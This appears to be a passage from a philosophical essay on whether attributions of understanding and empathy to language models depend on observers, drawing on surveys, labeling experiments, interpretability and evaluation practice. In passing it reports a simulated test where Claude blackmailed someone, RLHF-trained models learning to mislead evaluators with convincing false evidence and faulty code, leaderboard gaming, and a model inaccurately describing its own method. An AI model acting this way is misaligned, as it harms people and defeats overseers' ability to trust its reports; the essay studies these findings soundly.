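A defender could reply that longer interviews lead to more plausible verdicts. Enoch doesn't think that is enough, because a theory needs something in its favor besides giving the answers we want. The defender could also point out that we trust people more when they are better informed. Enoch answers that we do so because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that they are better at finding out something that doesn't depend on them.

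Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavor someone likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. Her favorite depends entirely on her, but these precautions still make sense because they give her an accurate impression of each flavor, unaffected by the toothpaste she used that morning. We can see that the precautions are good without knowing her favorite in advance. According to Sobel, informed desires have authority for the same reason. A desire based on a mistake is, in a sense, a desire for something other than what one would actually get.

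This is a good answer to Enoch, though he maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. It also helps with Clever Hans. The commission mistakenly believed that Hans got no help from his audience, so a defender of response-dependence can discount its verdict without assuming an independent fact about whether he could add.

But the answer doesn't suit Turing's game, because interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for a shy young person were responding to someone who didn't exist. If a response counts only when it is to the thing as it really is, the judges should know that it is a machine, and probably how it works, which leads back to the fully informed lawyer.

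Judging whether a model understands also differs from liking ice cream. Once the taster knows exactly what pistachio is like, she still has to like it or not, and her liking is not an opinion about some further fact. The lawyer, however, judges that the model understands, which does look like an opinion about such a fact. And if understanding did work like taste in ice cream, each judge would be the authority only on what counts as understanding for her.

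In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends idealization differently. Jurjako argues that any judgment that can be true must also be capable of being false, and that ideal conditions allow for this by distinguishing how things seem to someone from how they are. For example, someone in a dark room can get a color wrong even if colors depend on perceivers.

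This explains why a response-dependent account needs some conditions, but not which ones to choose. Counting only observers who have slept well would also leave room for error. For color, custom and biology largely settle the conditions. We have no comparable custom for judging language models, so Turing's average interrogator and an expert panel can both seem reasonable.

Jurjako also suggests, in the 2024 book *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view*, that science can give us grounds to revise an everyday view. People ordinarily take colors to be features of objects alone, but research on color vision has led some philosophers, including Curry, to hold that color depends on perceivers. Enoch accepts that his argument is less of a problem for someone who openly proposes such a revision.

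Attila Tanyi, one of Jurjako's critics, objects that some revisions have more serious consequences than others. We can change our theory of color and go on choosing paint as before. But if reasons for action turned out to depend on our responses, they might lose their authority over us. Understanding seems to fall in between. People often ask whether a model understands contracts because they want to know whether to rely on it. If the answer depended on how judges reacted, they would need to ask another question to find that out.

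Research on how people use the word "understanding" supports this. In four experiments reported in *Depth and deference* (2016), Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo found that people demanded more explanatory depth before crediting someone with understanding than with knowledge. This tendency was related to their willingness to defer to someone as an expert. If we credit people with understanding partly to mark whose advice to take, we have a reason to judge it accurately that we don't have when we judge ice cream.

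### What people say about models now

Few surveys ask directly whether language models understand. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. These researchers knew far more than the public about how such models work, yet they still disagreed. However, the question was about what some future model could do, and each researcher had to decide what counted as trivial, so two of them could have agreed about every fact and still answered differently.

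Most later surveys are about consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published the best-known one in 2024, based on answers US residents gave in 2023. A third of respondents said that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experience, and the rest gave it at least some chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more conscious experience to it. These users had more practice, which Hume's standard favors, but they may also have been fonder of ChatGPT, and some may have used it more because they already saw a mind in it.

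Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults the same question in the summer of 2024, with answers from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). This time 43% chose 1, and the median answer was 6. The claim that most people attribute some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT is based on the 57% who answered above 1, but it makes the public sound more convinced than it was.

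The participants also rated ChatGPT on twenty other mental states. States related to intelligence, such as reasoning, knowing and planning, averaged 59 out of 100, while emotions such as happiness and guilt averaged 12. People distinguish sharply between a model's ability to think and its ability to feel, so a survey about consciousness is a poor guide to whether they believe models understand. Participants' ratings of intelligence also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

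In another part of the study, participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population and could then change their answers after seeing advice presented as ChatGPT's. The advice came from earlier participants, who had been right about 62% of the time. The more intelligence people attributed to ChatGPT, the more often they took the advice. Attributing consciousness to it had no such effect. This fits Wilkenfeld and colleagues' finding about deference, but it also shows that people can defer for a bad reason, because the advice was no more accurate than their own guesses and following it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

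On average, experts are only slightly more doubtful than the public that AI systems have subjective experience. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1%, and the public's was 5%. The mean estimates were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group gave large numbers. The four-point gap between the means is small compared with the spread within each group, which had a standard deviation of over 20 points.

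But the researchers were less inclined to infer experience from performance. Most of the public thought that a machine would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so about any task on the list. Turing would have predicted roughly this of people who know how machines work. Both groups thought the expertise of AI researchers, neuroscientists, psychologists and AI ethicists should matter most in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. On this question, at least, the public prefers expert judges, similar to Hume's critics, to Turing's average interrogators.

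All these surveys take people's answers at face value. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. The same is surely true of "it understands me", which people also say of cats and cars. What a person says, what they sincerely believe and how they treat the model can differ, so a response-dependent account has to specify which of these responses counts.

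### Learning how a model works

If Turing was right, teaching people how language models work should make them attribute less to the models. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They recruited 470 US adults without specialized knowledge of AI and showed most of them one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One explained how a model generates text, another presented models as tools and described their uses, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The remaining participants saw no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

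The companion video raised these ratings, but the ones about mechanisms and about tools made no detectable difference. People who watched the companion video rated models 5.0 on average for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, compared with about 4.5 in the other groups, and 2.2 for emotional capacities, compared with 1.6. The effect remained when the researchers left out the capacities that the video mentioned. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings.

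This is weak evidence against Turing's prediction. Turing thought that following how a machine arrived at a particular answer would remove the temptation, but the participants got only a few minutes of general explanation. None of them gave ratings both before and after learning how models work, so the experiment can't show whether individuals changed their minds. They may also have heard much of the explanation before.

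The companion video is a bigger problem for a response-dependent account, because it raised ratings for reasoning without giving people any new information about what models can do or contain that would justify the increase. A defender can reply that the video distorts people's judgment, as colored light distorts how a tomato looks. She would then have to say what counts as a neutral condition for judging models, when almost everyone has already heard them described as assistants, companions or mere autocomplete.

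Chen, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025, nine months later, and the companion video had a similar effect. The average rating for the five cognitive capacities measured both times had fallen slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2, even though models had improved a great deal. Either the public's responses were not following what models could do, or people had begun to expect more before calling something reasoning.

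Some of the new participants first answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In the groups that had seen the companion or tool video, people who had used Theta rated models' cognitive capacities lower than people who hadn't. This analysis was exploratory, and there was no clear effect across all groups combined. Still, it suggests that people treat poor performance as a reason to rate models' capacities lower, as they would if they thought they were detecting those capacities.

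Technical knowledge doesn't always make people more reluctant to attribute mental states to language models. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious, and he tried to get it a lawyer. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that few if any experts agreed with him. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* treats the case as a warning that people with technical expertise can also mistake a model's fluent talk about itself for consciousness. Lemoine had technical knowledge and a lot of practice with the model. Hume would probably have asked whether he was free of prejudice, but it is hard to show that he was prejudiced without relying on the fact that he seems to have been wrong.

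### The model as its own judge

Lemoine relied heavily on what LaMDA wrote about itself, including that it was aware of its own existence. This suggests that the model could also be the observer whose responses count.

We give people's judgments about themselves a special status. If a woman sincerely says that she intends to phone her brother tonight, we accept that she does unless we have reason to suspect she is deceiving herself. Wright proposed that such judgments, made in suitable conditions, help to determine what a person intends, rather than reporting what she has found by introspection. If he is right, could a model's statements about itself play the same role?

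We can accept people's word about their intentions by default largely because they usually go on to do what they said they intended. Models' statements about themselves are less dependable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding two numbers by the method taught in school when it had used another.

Training can also change what models say about minds without making them better informed. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the effects of safety training from models, the models attributed considerably more mind to chatbots, and also to robots, animals and other natural things. The amount they attributed to chatbots went from less than people attribute on average to more. The experiment didn't test which answers were accurate. But if a model's judgment of chatbots depends so much on training meant for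 another purpose, neither judgment does much to settle how much mind chatbots have.

Models may still have limited access to their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey described inserting the activity pattern for a concept into a model's network and then asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The researchers knew which concept they had inserted, so they could check the model's answers. This is evidence that a model can sometimes detect its own internal states, and merely detecting a state doesn't bring it about.

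Self-report is a poor test of understanding in particular, even in people. A student may sincerely believe she understands a proof, then find that she can't explain the third line to a friend. We would say she had been mistaken. If people don't have the final say on whether they understand something, there is little reason to give a model the final say on its own understanding.

### Color or taste?

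Hume expected good critics to agree about most things, but he allowed for differences that are nobody's fault. A person might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume thought it futile to look for a standard that would settle such preferences.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey of how people react to passages of dialogue. Signs that a model was reflecting on its own thinking or expressing emotion influenced perceived consciousness more than apparent knowledge did. But the same sign could make one person more inclined to see consciousness and another less. People with normal eyesight, by contrast, agree that more light at the red end of the spectrum makes a surface look redder.

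Observers may also disagree because they have different experience with chatbots. One reader may take "I might be wrong about this" as a sign of real reflection, while another, who has seen chatbots write it hundreds of times, regards it as a habit from training. They disagree about what the sentence is evidence of, which they could investigate.

The surveys show wide variation, but mostly among people who were judging in poor conditions. Few had examined a model carefully, and none had seen both test results and internal evidence for the same system. People asked to name the colors of objects in a dim cellar would also give scattered answers, and we wouldn't conclude that color varies from person to person. The groups do broadly agree that models have far more capacity for thinking than for feeling. For understanding and reasoning, the data therefore look somewhat more like judgments of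 color in bad light than like judgments of taste. The main reason for hesitation is that language researchers, who were judging in fairly good conditions, split evenly in 2022.

In a better experiment, informed people would judge one model on one subject. The lawyers could question the model, record their verdicts separately, study the test results and the internal evidence, and then judge again. If their disagreement mostly disappeared, understanding would not be like taste. If it persisted, the organizers could ask them two narrower questions: whether the model would handle unfamiliar contracts correctly, and whether it represents the parties' obligations. Lawyers who agreed on both answers but still disagreed about whether the model understands would either be using the word in different senses or be in the position of Curry's priest and deacon.

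Agreement among the lawyers would not show that their responses make it true that the model understands. Good judges would also agree if they were all detecting the same fact, just as good thermometers in the same room give the same reading. Deciding between these explanations depends on whether lawyers who knew everything relevant about the model could still all be wrong, which can't be settled by a survey.

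## Whether empathy depends more on the observer than understanding does

The lawyers on the panel could all be wrong about whether a model understands contracts, but people are much less likely to be wrong about whether a message made them feel understood. Suppose Nora tells a chatbot that she has sold her late mother's house and is surprised at how relieved she is. The chatbot replies that relief often comes with guilt, and asks whether she has felt any. She has, and the reply makes her feel understood.

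If Nora calls the chatbot empathetic, she could mean several things. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) distinguishes cognitive empathy (accurately recognizing what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring about the person's wellbeing). Researchers also study whether the recipient feels heard or understood, and some treat this as central to empathy. *SENSE-7* (2025), a framework for studying long conversations with AI, classifies empathic behavior by how users perceive it.

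Recognizing Nora's guilt is an ability, and a small case of understanding a person. Nora has the best evidence about whether she felt guilty, but no special authority about how the chatbot arrived at its question. Many people feel guilty after selling a parent's house, so the chatbot may have produced a stock question that happened to fit. To find out, someone would have to see how it responds to people with less typical feelings, or look at what it represents while reading her message.

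Sharing her guilt or grief seems to require feeling something. If the chatbot feels nothing, neither Nora's response nor that of a panel of experts can change that.

What caring about her requires is less clear. A tired doctor may feel nothing for a patient at the end of a shift and still stay late to correct the patient's treatment. If caring means reliably acting for someone's good, a functionalist can look for it in what a model does, including when pleasing the user would be easier than helping her. One could define caring\* this way, as Schwitzgebel defined belief\* so that it doesn't require conscious experience. Anyone who thinks real concern has to be felt will say this definition leaves out the most important part.

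Only making Nora feel understood depends directly on her response. The transparency model fits this well, because for a reply to be comforting to her is just for it to comfort her. Whether a reply is comforting also varies from person to person, as tastiness does. But feeling understood is different from being understood. A letter written to another bereaved daughter and delivered to Nora by mistake might make her feel understood by someone who had never heard of her.

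### Who writes the more empathetic reply?

In most experiments, people rate replies written by AI as more empathetic than replies written by people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 556 participants. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better reply.

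In the first study, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online volunteers. The 54 raters gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 and the volunteers 3.50. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.73. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The third study used replies from five trained responders at a Toronto crisis line. Its 247 raters scored GPT-4's replies 4.08 on average and the responders' replies 3.47. GPT-4 led by 0.83 points among raters who didn't know who had written each reply and by 0.38 among those who did. In the last study, all 58 raters knew which replies were GPT-4's, and they still rated them as more understanding (d = 0.51) and much more caring (d = 1.02).

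The crisis responders are a weaker standard of comparison than they sound. They had trained to help people over the telephone, and in a supplementary comparison their written replies were rated no more compassionate than those of the selected volunteers. GPT-4 may be better than they are at writing a few kind sentences to a stranger without being better at helping someone through a crisis. The raters also had not lived through the experiences themselves.

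Recipients' ratings show a similar advantage. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from another person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers separately varied who wrote the reply and who participants were told had written it. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, participants in this study felt equally heard by Bing Chat and by other people when the labels were accurate.

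The results for doctors are similar to those for crisis responders. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy, in which AI replies generally scored at least as high as physicians' replies.

### The same words with a different label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of telling people that a reply came from a person. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by an AI. Those who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. They rated it lower if they suspected that the supposed person had used AI.

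In the first study in the series, the label made a difference of d = 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated it as a class project with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found d = 0.47 among the 272 participants in the analysis. The AI label lowered ratings for sharing feelings and for caring, but had no clear effect on ratings for recognizing feelings. Rubin and colleagues found much the same when they had the AI emphasize one kind of empathy at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that mainly showed recognition scored almost the same under either label, while replies that expressed shared feeling or concern scored higher when people thought a person had written them.

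Labeling a text as AI-generated does not always have a clear effect on how people rate its empathy. Festor and colleagues had people judge relationship advice that GPT-4 or a person had written for someone else. In their first experiment, with 641 participants in the analysis, the label had no significant effect on any rating. But the researchers had excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to recall what they had been told about the author. The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. Calling the advice AI-generated then lowered its ratings for overall quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21). The effect on caring narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. In both experiments, GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice for recognizing feelings and for caring, but not for sharing feelings.

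The effect was probably smaller partly because these participants were judging advice to someone else. A reader can judge whether a letter to a stranger is kind without minding much who wrote it. Festor and colleagues also chose texts that earlier readers had found especially humanlike, so ordinary chatbot prose might do worse.

An AI label can also help. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine arriving late for work and being scolded by a rude supervisor. The participants wrote about it to what they believed was either a coworker or an AI system, and all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from AI were less afraid of being judged (d = 0.44) and less anxious (d = 0.57). In a pilot study, people expected far less empathy from AI than from humans (d = 1.86), but they also expected AI to be much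 less inclined to think badly of them.

### What does the label tell people?

Anyone who gives a response-dependent account of empathy has to decide whether the proper judge knows who wrote the reply. Wine judges often hide the bottle, because a famous name can change how the wine tastes to them. But if an insurance company's software sends Nora a warm birthday card every year, hiding the sender wouldn't help her judge how much anyone cares about her birthday.

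If the label effect is a bias against machines, empathy is like the wine, and judges should not see the label. There is some evidence of a general bias. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found that people rated the same medical advice as less empathetic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought it came from AI. The lower reliability ratings suggest a general bias because advice can be reliable whether or not its author feels anything. But the label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand, and they may have had sensible doubts about an unfamiliar system's medical knowledge.

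The label matters more for sharing and caring than for recognizing. Bias doesn't explain this difference either, but it makes sense if people are treating the label as relevant information. They can tell from the words whether the author has identified Nora's guilt, so learning that the author is a machine shouldn't change that judgment much. The label matters more when they judge whether the author felt anything for her, because the words can't show that and people have good reason to think a machine is less likely than a person to have felt something.

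If this were the whole explanation, the label should have a much larger effect. Someone nearly certain that AI has no feelings should give it the lowest possible score for sharing a person's feelings. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the average score for emotional empathy fell only from 3.41 to 3.08 on a five-point scale. The participants may have been unsure whether AI has feelings, but it seems more likely that they were mostly rating how the text sounded. They were asked whether the author *seemed* to experience similar emotions, and a novelist can seem to experience emotions without actually feeling them.

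People may also value conscious concern for its own sake. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait just to have a person read about their experience, even though the person would not reply, so they can't have been hoping for better advice. Raveendhran and Foulk's finding that people are less anxious when they believe they are talking to a machine also fits, because people who think nobody is there to care about them also have nobody to be embarrassed in front of. A simple dislike of machines would not explain that finding.

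Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between accurately labeled human and AI replies. In four studies, participants chose a human reply between 57% and 62% of the time. In the last study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and later received replies to some of them. They rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard. However, they received AI replies only about situations for which they had chosen AI, and those situations may have been easier to answer well.

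These choices and ratings are puzzling only if they measure the same thing. People can want a human reply while admitting that the machine writes a better one, just as a parent may prefer her own child's drawing to a better one by a stranger. But the preference for human replies was modest, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The preference may also reflect a wish for contact with a human rather than with any conscious being. Researchers could separate these two wishes by testing whether the label matters less to people who think that AI is conscious.

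The experiments suggest that people distrust AI somewhat in general but also care whether anyone feels concern for them. So neither the labeled nor the unlabeled condition is the right one for empathy as a whole. Hiding the author is reasonable when testing whether a reply recognizes what someone feels. For feeling heard, both conditions give a true result, because Nora may feel heard before she learns that a machine wrote the reply and less so afterwards. For sharing and caring, choosing a condition doesn't solve the problem, since even judges who know about the label are only estimating what the author feels or wants. Choosing between the conditions is a version of the dilemma about how much to tell the lawyers.

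### Does empathy have to be felt?

People who think empathy requires feeling can point out that sharing an emotion means having one. They can also argue that felt concern gives kind words much of their value. Human attention is limited, so when a friend spends an evening listening to Nora, she learns that she matters to him. A chatbot gives her no such evidence, because it could comfort a million other people at the same moment. One user of a stress-relief chatbot, quoted in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, called "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying.

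The value of effort can be hard to separate from the value of feeling. In interviews for *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, a young person said "it hurt a little bit" that a teacher had used AI to write a school recommendation. The letter may have been excellent, but it suggested that the teacher had made little effort. A chatbot that answers Nora has not avoided effort in this way. Wenger and colleagues found that people thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones, perhaps because they judged effort by the finished text.

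Some psychologists, by contrast, argue that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for. AI doesn't get tired of listening, and it is available to people who have nobody else to talk to. Recipients can benefit without being deceived. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* quotes a user who told the chatbot that it had no emotions and added, "yet you go out of your way to help others".

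This is a good argument for offering people such chatbots, but it doesn't show that the benefit is what makes a chatbot empathetic. A sleeping pill or a favorite song might comfort Nora as much as the chatbot did, and neither has empathy. A defender could add that the comfort must come from a reply that recognizes what she feels. That would exclude the pill and the song, but the account would then depend partly on what the system can do, not only on Nora's response.

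The benefit also has to last, and a chatbot that agrees with everything Nora says might make her feel understood tonight but leave her more isolated in six months. Nearly all the experiments measured reactions to a single reply or a short exchange. Wenger and colleagues point out that nobody knows how a reply from a familiar AI compares with one from a friend. Zhao mentions an earlier survey that linked use of AI companions on Character.AI to lower wellbeing, but unhappy people may be more likely to use companions.

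Requiring feeling for every kind of empathy would also be too strict. A therapist who has heard a hundred stories like Nora's may recognize her guilt and help her with it without feeling sad himself, and we would probably still call him empathetic. So it seems best to say that sharing an emotion requires feeling but recognizing one does not, and to leave open whether caring does.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

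If Nora's response can't settle whether a chatbot shares her feelings, looking inside the model might. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross explain in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that the researchers found 171 such representations, including those for curiosity, frustration and desperation, and that these respond to the emotional content of a conversation.

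The researchers also changed the representations, much as others had done with Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In a simulated company where the model could blackmail someone, it did so 22% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when they strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. They concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning internal states that affect its behavior roughly as emotions affect ours, but they did not claim that it feels them.

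Goldenberg, who also worked on the labeling experiments with Rubin, thinks even this goes too far. Goldenberg and Gross require emotions to reorganize how a system processes information, though they don't require a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to run. They argue that Claude's representations only alter its output, as any other feature of the context would. They add that brain research has not found one consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so Claude's consistent patterns look more like the meanings of emotion words than like emotions.

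Their point about processing is less decisive than it sounds. A language model performs the same sequence of operations for every token, but some of those operations select which earlier parts of the text to draw on. A representation of fear could therefore change what the model attends to without changing the network's structure. Researchers could test whether this happens, and whether it lasts long enough to resemble an emotion.

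For empathy, it also matters whose emotion the model represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Writing about people requires tracking their emotions, so a model trained on human text would probably learn to represent fear and shame even if it had neither. The paper suggests that evidence of a model's own emotions would have to track what happens to the model itself, in ways it could not have learned from human descriptions.

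Interpretability can therefore show more about whether a model recognizes a feeling than about whether it shares that feeling. Nora never mentioned guilt. If the pattern for guilt became active as the model read her message, and suppressing that pattern stopped the model from asking about guilt, researchers would have good evidence that it had recognized what she might be feeling. To show that the model shared the guilt, they would also need to show that it was in a similar state itself. Even then, they would not know whether that state felt like anything.

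The blackmail experiment is somewhat more relevant to caring, because it shows that emotion-like representations can affect what a model does as well as how it sounds. A state that reliably led a model to protect users' interests, even when this annoyed them, would be good evidence of caring in the sense that doesn't require feeling. The experiment didn't test for such a state.

### Empathy compared with understanding and reasoning

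The three attributions depend on observers to different degrees. If a label tells a mathematician that a machine wrote a proof, she may like it less, but the proof remains valid. Whether the machine reached it by reasoning depends on the process that produced it, so reasoning depends the least of the three on how an observer responds.

A label is somewhat more informative about understanding, since a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person. But an observer's reaction doesn't determine any part of understanding as clearly as Nora's reaction determines whether she felt understood. Chen and colleagues suggest that understanding a person may involve a different notion from understanding a programming language. They also allow for accounts on which understanding requires subjective experience. That requirement is optional for understanding, but it is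 hard to see how anyone could share a feeling without having one.

If empathy means making someone feel understood, it therefore depends more on the observer than understanding does. If it means recognizing what someone feels, it is a kind of understanding, so it depends on the observer no more than understanding does. If it means sharing a feeling, it depends on what the system experiences. Users' responses don't determine what it experiences, and researchers don't yet know how to detect it.

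## What each view requires of an evaluation

Nora can say whether a chatbot made her feel understood without anyone testing the chatbot. It is harder for a hospital to find out whether a model understands drug interactions. The hospital could ask pharmacists to judge the model, give the model a test, or hire researchers to examine its internal workings. These methods may give conflicting results, and which result matters most depends on what understanding is.

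### Scores that come from judges

The best-known public ranking of language models relies on votes. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength such that

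> probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A model three times as strong as another should win 75% of the votes between them.

An expert panel has fewer judges, but they know the subject and usually take longer. They often score replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Because experts are slow and expensive, many researchers now have a second language model apply the rubric instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used model judges.

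If a "better" model just means one that the site's visitors prefer, their votes measure which model is better, apart from sampling error. But visitors don't vote on whether a model understands anything. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that preference votes favor replies that seem helpful and do little to ensure that replies are factually correct.

An expert panel's verdict would measure understanding itself if the transparency model were true and the panel members were suitable observers in suitable conditions. On the other views, a real panel can be wrong about the language model, so its verdict is only evidence of understanding. A model judge's score is nearly always only evidence too, since even someone who thinks that pharmacists' responses make it true that a model understands would use a model judge only as a cheap way to predict those responses.

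### When developers aim at the votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

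The researchers also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test with similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

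The site's operators rejected the findings. According to The Decoder, they wrote that if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the bias from picking the best version soon disappears as new votes come in. The site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release.

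The operators' first reply is reasonable if the ranking is supposed to measure what visitors prefer, because a company that learns from the votes how to please visitors makes its model more pleasing. But publishing the luckiest of 27 scores would misstate even how pleasing the model is. If someone reads the ranking as a measure of understanding, learning to please voters makes the score less informative, because a friendlier tone can win votes without improving the model's understanding.

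Small differences near the top of such a ranking also mean little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which model came first.

### Training a model to win approval

Developers also train models on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. This could teach the model to give better answers, or answers that people are more likely to accept.

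In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the coding task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

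| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models had become better at inventing convincing evidence and at writing faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tried.

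These figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never received the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive. When they fixed these problems for the reward based on arena votes and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only that setting and did not repeat the human evaluations.

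Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many developers shorten texts in this way and that real evaluators often have no time to check long documents. That doesn't make the original setup typical, but the experiment still shows that evaluators can become less accurate when a model learns to persuade without learning to be right. The experiment's critics agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

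On most views, such training makes a panel's approval weaker evidence of understanding, just as a leak of the questions makes an exam score weaker evidence of knowledge. On the transparency model, the approval of suitable judges isn't evidence of anything further, so someone who holds that view can't say that training weakens it as evidence. She can object that three minutes is too short, but a model trained on the approval of people who had an hour might learn to win them over too.

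### How much do the judges agree?

Researchers often defend a panel or a model judge by reporting how often two judges agree. That figure can be misleading when both judges usually give the same answer. Suppose two judges each assess 100 replies and each say "yes, this shows understanding" to 82 of them. They agree on 80 replies, which sounds good. The totals leave only one way to fill in the table:

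| | Second judge: yes | Second judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: yes | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| First judge: no | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

When the first judge said no, the second agreed only 8 times out of 18. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the probability that both would say yes or both would say no if each answered independently at their usual rate:

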